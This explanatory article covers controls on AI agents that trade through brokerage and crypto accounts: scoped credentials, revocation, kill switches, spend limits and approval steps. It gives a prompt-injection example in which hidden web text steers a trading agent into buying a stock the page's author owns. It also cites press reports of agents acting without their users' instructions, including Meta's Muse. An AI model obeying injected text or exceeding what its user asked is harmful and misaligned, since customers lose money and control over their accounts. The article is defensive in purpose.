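# Kill switches and revocable scoped credentials for AI agents that trade through brokerage and exchange accounts

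## How does an AI agent trade through a financial account, and where can it be stopped?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions without a person performing each step. During 2026, some brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges began to let such agents into their customers' accounts, where an agent can look up prices and balances, place orders and cancel them. Customers who allow this need a way to limit what the agent can do and to stop it. They usually rely on credentials with narrow permissions, limits that the platform enforces, and kill switches, which halt an agent's trading at once. A credential is the password, key or token that the platform accepts as proof of authority.

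Computers have traded automatically for decades, but autonomous financial agents are new. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that handle money, defines them as agents that plan and execute transactions without a person approving each one. It distinguishes them from older trading bots, which follow fixed rules, and from "co-pilot" tools, which wait for a human to confirm. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert at FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, uses a looser category of "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, generate strategies and execute trades under varying degrees of oversight. The same connection can be used with or without approval of each order. The AI link at Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, at first only drafted orders for the customer to confirm, but in October 2026 the company announced that eligible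 clients could let the connected AI submit orders without the client approving each one.

### The path of one order

Suppose a customer types, "Buy 100 shares of Ford, but pay no more than $12 each." The message goes to the program that runs the agent, either on the customer's computer or on the servers of an AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The language model turns the request into steps, and the program carries them out by calling tools that the brokerage offers.

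Most of the new connections offer those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI software to outside services. The brokerage runs an MCP server that lists the tools, and the agent's program picks one and fills in the details. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page for customers of the US brokerage, listed the tools available in June 2026. An agent placing the Ford order could request a price with `get_equity_quote​s`, simulate the order and collect any warnings with `review_equity_order`, and submit it with `place_equity_order`. It could then track the order with `get_equity_orders` and cancel it with `cancel_equity_order`.

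An agent can also call a platform's ordinary programming interface (API) without MCP. Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, offered both routes when it opened to agents, with MCP for agents that run in a web browser and a command-line tool for those that run in a terminal. Either way, the request reaches a gateway, the server that checks the credential and lets the request through or refuses it.

The gateway checks different credentials depending on the route. Coinbase's command-line tool uses an API key, a long-lived secret that the customer creates in advance and whose permissions are fixed at creation. Anyone who holds the key can use it. MCP connections normally use OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The customer signs in with the platform and approves the connection, and an authorization server then issues an access token,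 which the program sends with every request. Access tokens are short-lived, according to a guide to OAuth from WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software. So that the customer doesn't have to sign in again whenever one expires, the server may also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and can only be used to get new access tokens.

Each token has a scope, which is the set of actions, accounts and products it is valid for. A token might cover reading balances but not placing orders. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the server must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server. The server returns error 401 if the token is invalid or expired. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should return error 403 and state the scope the request needs. The agent's program can then ask for that wider scope,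 and the specification recommends that programs acting for a user try this. The customer may therefore receive a request to grant the missing permission, and the restriction lasts only as long as the customer declines or the platform does not offer that permission.

MCP does not guarantee any of this. Its specification makes authorization optional, and programs that talk to a server on the same machine are meant to take their credentials from that machine's settings. This is partly historical. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, MCP's designers first had in mind a single AI application talking to a local process. A brokerage that exposes trading tools over the internet has to add authorization itself.

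After the Ford order passes the gateway, the platform handles it much like any other order. It runs a risk check to see whether the account has the $1,200 the order could cost, whether customers can currently trade the stock, and whether the order breaks a limit on the account. Some platforms hold the order at this point until the customer confirms it. The brokerage then sends it to a stock exchange or another trading venue. A crypto exchange usually runs the market itself, so orders there don't leave the platform.

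Say Ford is trading at $12.10. The order is now an open order, which means the market has accepted it but not fully executed it, and the customer can still cancel it. An hour later the price dips and someone sells 40 shares at $12. The account now holds a position of 40 shares, which cost $480, and still has an open order for 60. Cancelling the order prevents the purchase of those 60 shares, but the customer can only get out of the position by selling the 40 shares at whatever price the market then offers. If Ford drops to $11, the position has lost $40 whether or not the agent is still running.

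### Four places to intervene

A person or a rule can break into this sequence at four places, and different parties control them.

| Place | Who controls it | Effect of intervening there |
|---|---|---|
| The program running the agent | The user and the AI provider; the platform, if the agent is part of its own app | No new requests from that program |
| The credential | The platform issues and withdraws it, usually when the user asks | The gateway refuses further requests |
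| The account's limits | The platform enforces them; the user sets some of them | The platform rejects orders outside the limits |
| The order at the market | The user, agent or platform asks for cancellation; the exchange carries it out | The unexecuted part disappears |

A customer will first think of stopping the agent at the program itself, which is often where the brokerage has the least control. Robinhood (2026) states in its launch announcement that when customers bring their own agents, the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents." For its later in-app agents, however, Robinhood supplies the program and the customer only picks a model. Even then, closing the app does not necessarily stop the agent. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a feature called Loops, which can run a strategy overnight.

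An approval step can be in the agent's program or on the trading platform. In June 2026 Interactive Brokers (2026) required customers to review every AI-drafted order in a separate tab of its own platform before it went to market, and the agent could not bypass this step. Robinhood warns on its help page that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. An approval requirement that exists only in the agent's instructions is weaker because it depends on the agent interpreting them correctly.

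Credentials are harder to track when another company connects the agent to the broker. Connect Trade, for example, sells a single MCP server through which financial apps can connect AI models to accounts at more than 20 brokers (Connect Trade, 2026). The customer authorises a connection at the broker, and the agent reaches the account through the intermediary. Revoking the agent's access at one end may leave the other connection active.

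Limits on the account work whatever the agent is doing and whether or not anyone is watching. The last and least dependable place to stop a trade is at the market, because a cancellation has to arrive before the order is filled. An exchange can also suspend trading in a stock, but it does so for everyone and for its own reasons, so no customer can count on it to stop one agent.

### Restricting, halting and revoking

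Three different actions tend to go under the name of "stopping" an agent. The Ford order separates them.

Restricting in advance means setting a limit before the agent acts. If the customer had capped each order at $500, the platform's risk check would have refused the $1,200 order before it reached the market. This works even if the customer doesn't notice the problem, but it requires the customer to foresee roughly what might go wrong.

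A kill switch halts an agent while it is working. If the agent has bought 40 shares and has 60 still on order, the halt blocks new orders, and some kill switches also cancel the order for the remaining 60. The agent may keep its credential, continue reading the account, and resume trading when the customer allows it.

Revoking means withdrawing the credential, after which the gateway should refuse every request, including a request to read the balance. The order for 60 shares can still execute after the agent has lost all access, because the market accepted it while the credential was valid, so the platform has to cancel it separately to prevent that. The customer has to issue a new credential before the agent can start again.

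None of these actions by itself sells the 40 shares. Product language tends to blur the other differences between them. In its announcement, Robinhood tells customers who need "to pause trading" that they can disconnect the agent with a tap, which presents a halt and a disconnection as the same action. The difference hardly matters to a customer with no open orders, but it matters a good deal if an order is still open at the market or if the agent lost access while closing a losing position.

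### What the controls have to meet

The most common problem is probably the agent's own error. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information. Interactive Brokers offers clients a sample instruction to trim any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning. In a $100,000 portfolio with $12,000 in one stock, an agent following this instruction would sell $4,000 worth. If the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived, the agent might sell another $4,000, leaving the holding at 4%. The credential would be valid, and a cap of $5,000 per order would allow both sales. A limit on total daily sales might catch the second one, as might a customer who saw two notifications instead of one.

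In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will process, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Mao and colleagues list an unauthorised trade among the possible results. For example, a customer might ask for a summary of the day's news on Ford, and one of the web pages might contain invisible text telling any trading agent to put its spare cash into a little-traded stock that the page's author already owns. The gateway would accept the resulting order because it carries a valid token with the right scope. Stopping it requires another control, such as a list of permitted products, a small balance or a human approval step that the agent can't control.

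An agent's credential can be stolen even if the agent has done nothing wrong. For example, a customer might save an API key in a settings file and later upload the whole folder to a public code-sharing site, where a stranger copies the key. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* notes that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent logging in with the customer's password from the customer. By the same logic, a thief with the agent's key can pass for the agent. Shutting down the agent's program does not stop the thief, who is not using it. The customer has to revoke the key, and until then the account's limits bound the damage. A key without permission to withdraw money gives only limited protection, because the thief can still make the account buy an obscure token that the thief is selling at an inflated price.

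### How far agent trading had spread by late 2026

Retail platforms opened to agents within a few months of one another. Public, a US brokerage, began rolling out its in-app agents in March 2026 and had extended them to all users by August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*. Webull launched its MCP server in April but didn't announce it until June 11 (Webull, 2026). Robinhood let customers connect their own agents from May 27. Coinbase followed in June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Interactive Brokers started with Anthropic's Claude, added ChatGPT and Grok in June, and opened to every MCP-based tool in late July.

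Brokers outside the United States made the same change. Questrade announced its MCP connection in late July and claimed to be the first in Canada, as BetaKit's *Questrade is remaking its platform for an AI-driven investing market* reports. In Germany, Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Scalable Capital öffnet seine Brokerage-Plattform für KI-Assistenten via MCP* (2026). Charles Schwab, which is far larger than most of these brokers, moved later. It outlined a limited pilot on October 15, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). In November the pilot was still open only to selected clients using Claude.

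The widest release came at the end of September, when Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers. But according to company figures reported by Roberts, just over 150,000 customers, or about one in 200, had opened accounts for their own agents since the spring. Roberts also reports the company's figure of nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, which probably includes tool calls of every kind, such as price checks. If they were all trades, each of those accounts would average about 200 a day, and the total would be almost three times the 10.7 million daily trades that Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* reports for Schwab's entire business.

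## Why does an agent need a credential of its own instead of the customer's password?

The easiest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the customer's username and password. This works at any bank or brokerage with a website, even one that offers no connection for agents, because the agent can log in and use the site as the customer would. In October 2026, several of the largest US financial firms said they were blocking agents that logged in this way. The technical objection to password sharing holds even if, as critics suspect, the firms are protecting their own profits.

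### What a shared password prevents

The platform can't tell an agent using the customer's password from the customer, so the agent's logins appear in its records as more logins by the customer. If the agent sells the customer's Ford shares overnight and the customer disputes the sale in the morning, the records show that the customer made it. According to National Law Review, this kind of access also defeats multi-factor authentication, in which the platform asks for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. A customer who wants the agent to get in will pass the code along, and after that the platform still can't tell who is acting.

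Platforms can still guess when an agent is using a customer's password. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. But banks have to infer this from indirect signs, such as an unfamiliar device or unusually fast clicking, which don't show whose agent it is. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* warns that banks cannot reliably distinguish an AI that the customer authorised from a malicious bot. Meta, which launched a personal AI agent called Muse in September 2026, says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to a company when such an agent is acting for a customer. That might help companies recognise legitimate agents, but a thief's program could omit the signal.

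A password also gives an agent every permission the customer has. A customer who wants the agent only to watch prices can't set that limit on a login page, so the agent can also trade and, at most banks, send money to a new payee.

Sharing the password also makes it awkward to cut the agent off. The customer can change the password, but this locks out every other program that used it and may not be enough to stop the agent. National Law Review advises banks to be able to reset a customer's registered devices as well as the password, presumably because an agent that has registered a device as trusted could still get in after a password change.

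The platform has the same difficulty, as a 2025 dispute showed. Some financial advisers used services such as Pontera, which accessed clients' workplace retirement accounts with the clients' own logins. Fidelity and Schwab responded by making those clients reset their credentials. According to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*, some Fidelity customers temporarily lost access to their retirement savings, and a few allegedly had to email copies of a driver's licence or passport to get back in.

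### One credential for each agent

An API key made for one agent solves all three problems. The agent sends the key with every request, so the platform can record which program made the request. The key has only the permissions the customer selected, and the customer can delete it without changing the password. An OAuth grant has the same advantages, although after the customer revokes it, the agent may keep some access until its current token expires.

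These advantages largely disappear if several agents share one key. Suppose a customer has three agents using the same key. One watches prices, another rebalances a retirement portfolio every month, and the third trades Ford stock. The key has to permit trading for the last two, so the price watcher can trade as well. If the account then buys 5,000 shares of a company the customer has never heard of, the platform's records identify the key but not the agent that used it. The customer could compare the time of the order with each agent's logs, but it is quicker to delete the key, which stops all three agents. If the rebalancing agent has just sold a bond fund and not yet bought the stock fund meant to replace it, the money stays in cash until the customer sets up a new key. With separate keys, the customer could delete the right one immediately, and the price watcher's key would not permit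 purchases at all.

With OAuth, several agents running inside one AI app may still share a grant, because a grant usually belongs to an application. The broker will then see only the app. When requests go through an intermediary such as Connect Trade, the broker can tell the agents apart only if the intermediary passes on which one sent each request.

Companies have long handled human delegates in a similar way. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the fintech company Embat, points out that businesses let other people act on their bank accounts through mandates, which set limits, require a second approval and record who authorised what. He says in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) that agents "should not hold open-ended credentials" and should get a similar digital mandate.

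Card companies have taken this furthest. *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Visa and Mastercard supply tokens that stand in for the real card number and can include a spending limit and details of the product the customer wants. Where an agent can't use such a token, the payments company Stripe can issue a virtual card for the exact price of the purchase. The card works only once, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. Merchants complain, however, that these virtual cards can carry higher fees and make returns harder to process.

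### Open banking and its limits

Financial firms had a similar argument over budgeting apps. Many used to collect customers' passwords, log in as the customer and copy the figures off the page, which is known as screen scraping. Open banking replaces screen scraping with a data connection that the customer authorises at the bank. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body, publishes a common API for such connections. Fong, a Hong Kong technology commentator, argues that banks should adopt this API for agents, and that they will keep treating outside agents as threats until revocable tokens replace shared passwords.

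Agents already use open banking to read accounts. Anthropic's Claude can view a US customer's financial data through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, but cannot move money, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance*.

US law has not settled what banks owe such services. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, known as Section 1033, that required banks to make account data available through developer interfaces and barred them from charging for it. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. According to National Law Review, a final rule endorsing token-based access, with reasonable fees, would give banks a legal basis and a financial incentive to admit agents as authorised third parties. But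 the rule covers data, so it would not oblige a broker to accept an agent's orders. An agent that trades therefore depends on whatever connection the broker chooses to offer.

### The restrictions of October 2026

JPMorgan Chase started the public dispute on October 13, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not give every outside agent access. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said. A spokeswoman said that the bank already blocked external agents from acting for retail customers. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on October 15 that his firm was blocking agents that logged in as clients. Citigroup made a similar statement the next day, and the *Financial Times* reported that Bank of America was restricting agents. Axios reported on October 22 that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking them.

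The evidence about what the agents did is limited. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that banks had found agents inside customer accounts, that some agents had contacted bank call centres, and that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that Reuters confirmed only that banks were blocking agents. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money.

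In many of the cases Axios described, customers had willingly handed over their logins. The investor David Sacks argued that this might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). Shared passwords make the question harder to settle, because a bank that sees only the customer's login can't easily tell whether the customer or the agent decided on an odd transfer.

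PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta employees told the company in November that Muse had taken actions they had not requested. This later evidence makes the Axios claims more plausible, although it comes from outside banking.

Wurster has given the only figures on how often agents try to log in. He told Bloomberg in mid-October that Schwab was blocking unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week. On October 28 he told a conference that a particular agent might try "30, 40, 50 times" a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Either number is tiny for a firm with millions of clients, and Wurster takes this as a sign that few of them want to hand over their credentials. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the agents it detects, which leaves out the ones that imitate a customer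 best.

Schwab's alternative is a set of MCP connections that it controls. Wurster said on the earnings call that Schwab decides how AI models authenticate and when they can connect, and that it does "not allow them to move money". Schwab enforces that restriction through the permissions it sets, because MCP itself can carry transfer requests as well as price checks.

Only some of these connections are read-only, although several news reports describe them that way. Schwab gives Claude for Financial Advisors, Anthropic's product for investment advisers, read-only access. But Wurster also said on the call that a growing number of clients were already trading through language models and APIs. "Moving money" here seems to mean sending it out of the account, not trading within it.

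### Security or deposits?

The firms' stated reasons are control and liability. With an outside agent, Wurster told Bloomberg, "something could go wrong and who's liable?", as Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports. Dimon said customers who give agents access "should understand the liability transfer", as quoted by Pan of the *Epoch Times*. JPMorgan has written that transfer into customer terms that take effect in January 2027.

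The objection is that banks also profit when customers leave their money where it is. The average checking account paid about 0.1% interest in autumn 2026, while some online accounts paid 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is about $10 a year compared with $330 to $500. An agent could watch the rates and move the money without the customer having to think about it. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the possible result an "agentic bank run", and National Law Review cites an estimate that it could cost banks $47 billion a year.

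Schwab is also exposed, because it earns much of its interest income by investing clients' idle cash at higher rates than it pays them. Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of the estate-planning company Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that moving cash automatically would be bad for banks because "friction keeps money sitting in cash" that they can lend out. He still wants a human to approve transactions, since nobody can undo a wire transfer.

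Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear of an AI-driven exodus "completely overdone". He told analysts that high-rate accounts have existed for years and that anyone who wants one can quickly switch online. This is true, but it doesn't really answer Lohrfink's point that most people never get round to switching. An agent would do it for them. Wells Fargo did act consistently with Scharf's view, issuing terms, effective November 24, under which customers use agents at their own risk, rather than blocking agents outright.

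Most of what the other firms did fits either motive, because a ban on transfers protects customers from theft and also keeps their cash at the firm. Two details suggest that security is a real motive. Schwab lets some clients trade through AI, and an agent with that permission could presumably move idle cash into an exchange-traded fund of Treasury bills, which would reduce Schwab's income even though the money stayed in the account. A firm that cared only about cheap cash would have prevented that too. JPMorgan has blocked agents from paying with card details that customers gave them and has been slow to adopt the new card tokens, even though credit card purchases don't move deposits to a rival bank.

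But security alone doesn't explain why JPMorgan offers outside agents no safe way to make even a small transfer. A credential limited to, say, $200 a month and one approved payee would deal with most of the dangers of a shared password. The bank says it is building tools to protect customers but has given no timetable for letting agents act on accounts. Meanwhile, it is testing its own cash-management tool, Smart Cash, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter*.

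Some smaller banks are giving agents access to accounts (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*), and American Express is an authorised connection in Muse that lets customers grant, limit and revoke the agent's access. If these competitors avoid serious losses, the large banks will find it harder to defend a complete ban on security grounds.

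## What can be limited before the agent starts trading?

A customer who gives an agent its own credential can also decide what that credential allows. Platforms let customers restrict what the agent can do, which accounts and products it can use, which computers it can connect from and how large its orders can be. Some also ask the customer to approve each order. Most of these settings control how much the agent can trade, but the customer's possible loss depends more on how much money the agent can reach and what it buys.

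### Actions

Crypto exchanges usually let the customer choose separately whether an API key can read the account, trade or withdraw money. *AI Trading Agents*, an article by the exchange Bitfinex, describes this split for Bitfinex keys. Coinbase has another permission for transfers between a customer's portfolios, which are separate balances within one account.

An agent with read-only access can't trade, even if someone tells it to, but it can still leak what it reads. The company that runs the language model receives data about the customer's holdings, and a malicious web page might trick the agent into sending that data elsewhere.

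Permission to trade normally covers both buying and selling. A customer who wants an agent only to sell off an old holding can't set that limit with Coinbase's Trade permission, which also lets the agent buy.

Withdrawals are the most dangerous permission on a crypto exchange because nobody can reverse most crypto transfers. Coinbase's agent tools can't send crypto or cash out of the customer's account, except for payments of up to 5 USDC each to approved data providers (USDC is a digital token designed to be worth $1). Robinhood's June 2026 list of agent tools had no withdrawal tool either. Blocking withdrawals doesn't prevent theft through trades, such as forced purchases of a worthless token.

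Default permissions aren't always the narrowest available. Coinbase tells customers to enable both Trade and Transfer when they create an API key for the command-line tool. An agent that trades in a single portfolio doesn't need Transfer, so the customer can leave it off.

### Accounts

The simplest way to limit losses is to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. Coinbase recommends that customers create a portfolio for the agent, put in only what they are willing to risk, and share only that portfolio when they approve the connection. Coinbase compared this to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account when it launched the product in June, and said that the agent would not see the customer's other holdings.

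The separation fails if the customer also gives the agent access to the main portfolio. If the main portfolio holds $40,000 and the agent's holds $5,000, an agent with access to both and permission to transfer could move the $40,000 into its own portfolio and trade with it. Coinbase gives a sample command for moving $100 from the main portfolio to the agent's. Coinbase's spend limits don't apply to such transfers, although they still apply to the trades that follow.

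Isolated portfolios can also trade only spot crypto, meaning the asset itself rather than contracts on its price. US futures trade only in the customer's default portfolio, so a customer who wants an agent to trade them has to give the agent access to that portfolio. Isolation would be more useful for futures than for spot crypto, because futures can lose money much faster.

Some customers may never learn that they can limit an agent to a separate portfolio. Coinbase's page for customers recommends setting one up before connecting, but its setup guide for agents says to explain the option only if the user asks about limiting access or about portfolios, and adds, "Don't bring this up otherwise." The approval screen still asks which portfolios to share, but a customer with only one has no other to choose.

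According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can place trades only in a dedicated Agentic account, which the customer must open and fund. But the agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances and order history.

This wide read access has a legitimate use: a customer with $80,000 of technology shares in the main account might want the agent to avoid buying more of them with the $2,000 in its own account. But a successful prompt injection could expose all of the customer's finances, even though it could only trade with the $2,000.

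The $2,000 caps trading losses only if the agent can't borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, warns that customers can lose more than they originally invested if they open the agent's account as a margin account, which allows borrowing from the broker.

### Products

A limit on products would let an agent buy shares but stop it from trading derivatives. Coinbase has announced a setting that will let customers switch crypto, equities and derivatives on or off separately, but it was not yet available when The Paypers described it in November 2026.

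On other platforms, the available tools determine what an agent can trade. In June, Robinhood's agents could only buy and sell shares. They can now also trade options and crypto, Finder reports, but still can't trade futures or place options orders that combine several contracts. Customers can't rely on these restrictions, because the platform may lift them by adding the missing features.

Broad categories also cover very different assets. Coinbase offers more than 900 crypto trading pairs, and a switch for "crypto" applies equally to bitcoin and the least traded token. Bitfinex recommends excluding small, thinly traded assets. Such a rule would address the worthless-token attack much better than a category switch, because the attacker needs a token whose price a few orders can move.

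### Network addresses

A customer can also restrict some API keys to particular IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The exchange then refuses requests from any other address. Coinbase lets customers set a range of addresses when they create a key, and Bitfinex accepts up to 20 addresses per key.

Restricting an API key to certain IP addresses is mainly a defence against theft of the key. Bitfinex cites the 2022 and 2023 breaches at 3Commas, a company that runs trading bots. The breaches exposed around 100,000 customer API keys and contributed to losses of more than $20 million. Many of the keys had broader permissions than the bots needed. If a customer had restricted a key to 3Commas's own addresses, a thief who copied it would have had to send orders from inside the company's systems.

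An address list doesn't stop orders caused by an agent's own mistakes or by prompt injection, because those orders come from an approved computer. It is also awkward for people who run an agent at home. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, and the agent might stop working until the customer updates the list. Coinbase's instructions include an option to allow requests from any address, which avoids this problem but removes the protection.

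### Order size and daily volume

Coinbase announced its current spending controls on November 11, 2026, according to PYMNTS. The customer can set a maximum dollar value for each order and another for all orders in the past 24 hours. If the customer sets neither, Coinbase doesn't cap the agent's orders.

Coinbase runs these checks on its own servers. It checks edited orders as well as new ones, so an agent can't place a $50 order and then raise it to $5,000. If an order would exceed a limit, Coinbase refuses the whole order and states how much of the limit is left. While a limit is in force, it also refuses any order it can't value, but cancellations always go through.

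The agent can read its limits but can't change them through the connection. The customer changes them in the Coinbase app or on the website, after logging in with a password and two-factor authentication. This protection assumes that the agent has no other access to the account. An agent that also controls the customer's web browser might find the settings page already open and logged in.

Some transactions don't count towards the limits:

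- **Closing a position.** The agent can get out of a trade even if it has used up its daily limit. This also means that a confused agent could close a large position at a bad moment, and the order cap wouldn't stop it.
- **Exits attached to an order.** An agent can buy ether with an instruction to sell if the price falls 10%. Coinbase doesn't apply the limits to that sale, which is sensible, because a protective sale that a spending cap blocks is worse than useless.
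- **Conversions.** The examples in Coinbase's documentation exchange dollars for USDC or the reverse, which carries little risk.
- **Transfers between the customer's portfolios.** These can increase the amount of money that the agent has to trade with.

A market order, which buys at whatever price is available, can also cost more than the cap. Coinbase values each order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees. Suppose ether is at $4,000 and the agent orders 0.025 ether. Coinbase values the order at $100 and lets it through, but if it fills at an average price of $4,120, the customer pays $103 plus fees. Coinbase's *Trading Rules* explain that a large market order may fill at several different prices.

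The overrun is usually small. According to Coinbase's 2024 help page *Understanding the order types*, a market order for most assets stops executing once it has moved the price by 10%. In this example, the order would buy only below $4,400 and cost less than $110 before fees. The customer can avoid the overrun by having the agent specify the amount to spend ("buy $100 of ether") instead of the quantity.

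### A $5,000 portfolio

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an isolated Coinbase portfolio and sets limits of $100 per order and $1,000 per 24 hours. The agent misreads an article and tries to put all $5,000 into one small token, but Coinbase refuses the order. The agent then buys $100 of the token ten times within a few minutes, and Coinbase refuses the eleventh order.

On Tuesday at 9:00 the first of Monday's orders drops out of the 24-hour window, and the agent can start buying again. If nobody intervenes, it will spend the last of the $5,000 shortly after 9:00 on Friday. A customer who checks the account every evening will find the problem on Monday, with $1,000 in the token and $4,000 still in cash. A customer who checks only at weekends will find no cash left, and the limits will have done little except spread the purchases over the week.

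The rolling window is a little stricter than a limit that resets at midnight, which would let the agent spend $1,000 just before the reset and another $1,000 just after.

If the token becomes worthless on Monday night, the customer loses about $1,000. The daily limit therefore roughly caps the loss from one day's purchases of spot crypto, but it doesn't cap losses on anything the agent bought earlier.

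If the agent instead spends four days buying $4,000 of ether, as the customer asked, and ether falls 30% overnight the following week, the customer loses $1,200. That is more than the daily limit, even though the agent placed no orders that day. The limits don't prevent this loss because they apply to orders, not to changes in the portfolio's value between orders. Coinbase's separate auto-stop setting does respond to losses, but only after they have happened.

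Order size is an even weaker guide to possible loss with futures. A trader who buys a futures contract puts down a deposit, called margin, but gains or loses on the full value of the contract. With $100 of margin, a trader might hold a contract on $1,000 of bitcoin. If bitcoin falls 15%, the trader loses $150, more than the deposit, unless the exchange closes the position first.

A $100 order cap would prevent this if Coinbase counts the order's full $1,000 value, but not if it counts only the margin. Coinbase's documentation says that the limits apply to futures but doesn't specify which amount it counts.

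Even a cap on the full value doesn't always limit the loss. An agent can sell a futures contract to bet that a price will fall. If it sells a contract on $100 worth of a token and the token triples in price, the position loses $200. In principle the loss has no upper limit, because the price can keep rising. The $5,000 balance doesn't reliably limit the loss either, since US futures don't trade in isolated portfolios and the customer would have to give the agent access to the default one.

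### Do sales count?

Coinbase describes the daily limit as the most that "all orders together" can be worth, which suggests that sales count as well as purchases. The Paypers also calls it a volume limit. But Coinbase names it a "spend limit", which could mean that only purchases count. Its exemption for closing a position makes it even less clear whether sales count. Closing a futures position means making the opposite trade to end the contract. With spot crypto, it could mean selling an entire holding, or the exemption might not apply at all.

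The answer matters most when the agent needs to sell quickly. After the 30% fall, the customer in the example has $2,800 of ether left. If ordinary sales count and the exemption doesn't apply, the agent needs 28 orders of $100 to sell it all. It can place ten immediately, ten more after 24 hours and the last eight after 48 hours. The price could fall much further in that time. The customer could avoid the delay by raising the limits or selling the ether themselves in the app.

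Counting sales as well as purchases toward the daily limit helps contain trading costs. An agent that buys and sells all day loses a little on every trade through fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. If that cost is 1% per trade, $1,000 of daily volume costs $10 a day, or about $300 a month, which is 6% of the $5,000 portfolio. If only purchases counted, the agent could also sell $1,000 each day, which would double the cost.

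Customers can test whether sales count toward the daily limit. On a day with no other agent orders, they could remove the per-order limit and set the daily limit to $20. They could then have the agent sell $10 of a larger ether holding and try to buy $15 of ether. If Coinbase refuses the purchase and says that $10 is left, the sale counted. The test wouldn't show how Coinbase treats the sale of a whole holding.

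Crypto wallets differ in how they count swaps against a spending limit. In an example from MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, an agent that swaps $10 of USDC for ether and later swaps the ether for another dollar token uses $20 of its limit. Circle, which issues USDC, counts a swap once, when the agent authorises another program to take the tokens, and it counts the full amount authorised. An agent that authorises $500 for a $100 swap therefore uses $500 of its limit. The same daily limit may restrict an agent quite differently from one platform to another.

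### Approval of each order

Requiring a person to approve each order can stop mistakes that no numerical limit would catch, such as a $90 purchase of the wrong company's shares. Whether an agent has to wait for approval depends on how the customer connected it, even on the same platform.

| Connection, late 2026 | Approval before an order |
|---|---|
| Robinhood's in-app agents | On by default, but the customer can turn it off |
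| Outside agent connected to Robinhood | Robinhood is still introducing its own approvals; otherwise it depends on the agent |
| Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin | Coinbase shows a confirmation card |
| Custom connection from ChatGPT to Coinbase | No Coinbase card; it depends on ChatGPT's settings and the agent |

When Robinhood opened to outside agents in May, it said only that agents would preview trades "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026). It let customers require their approval for every purchase on its credit card for agents, but described no such setting for trades. *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's page for its later in-app agents, presents trade approvals as a standard control.

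An agent may ask for confirmation even if the platform doesn't require it. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked the customer to confirm in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order straight away. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version accepted. These differences come from the AI products, so a software update could change them without Coinbase or the customer choosing the change.

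Approval also takes a person's time. The terms for Robinhood's employee test allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. A task that places one order each time would generate 390 approval requests in a regular US trading day. Hardly anyone would read them all, and the customer would probably start approving them by habit or turn approvals off. Under the test terms, an automated task could then keep trading until the customer paused or deleted it.

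MetaMask's recommended mode lets the agent trade freely up to a daily limit and asks the customer for two-factor approval only when a transaction would exceed it. This resembles what Mao and colleagues call supervised autonomy, in which the agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits and humans decide on the exceptions. The customer gets fewer approval requests and has more reason to read each one. But a bad trade within the limit goes through without anyone seeing it first.

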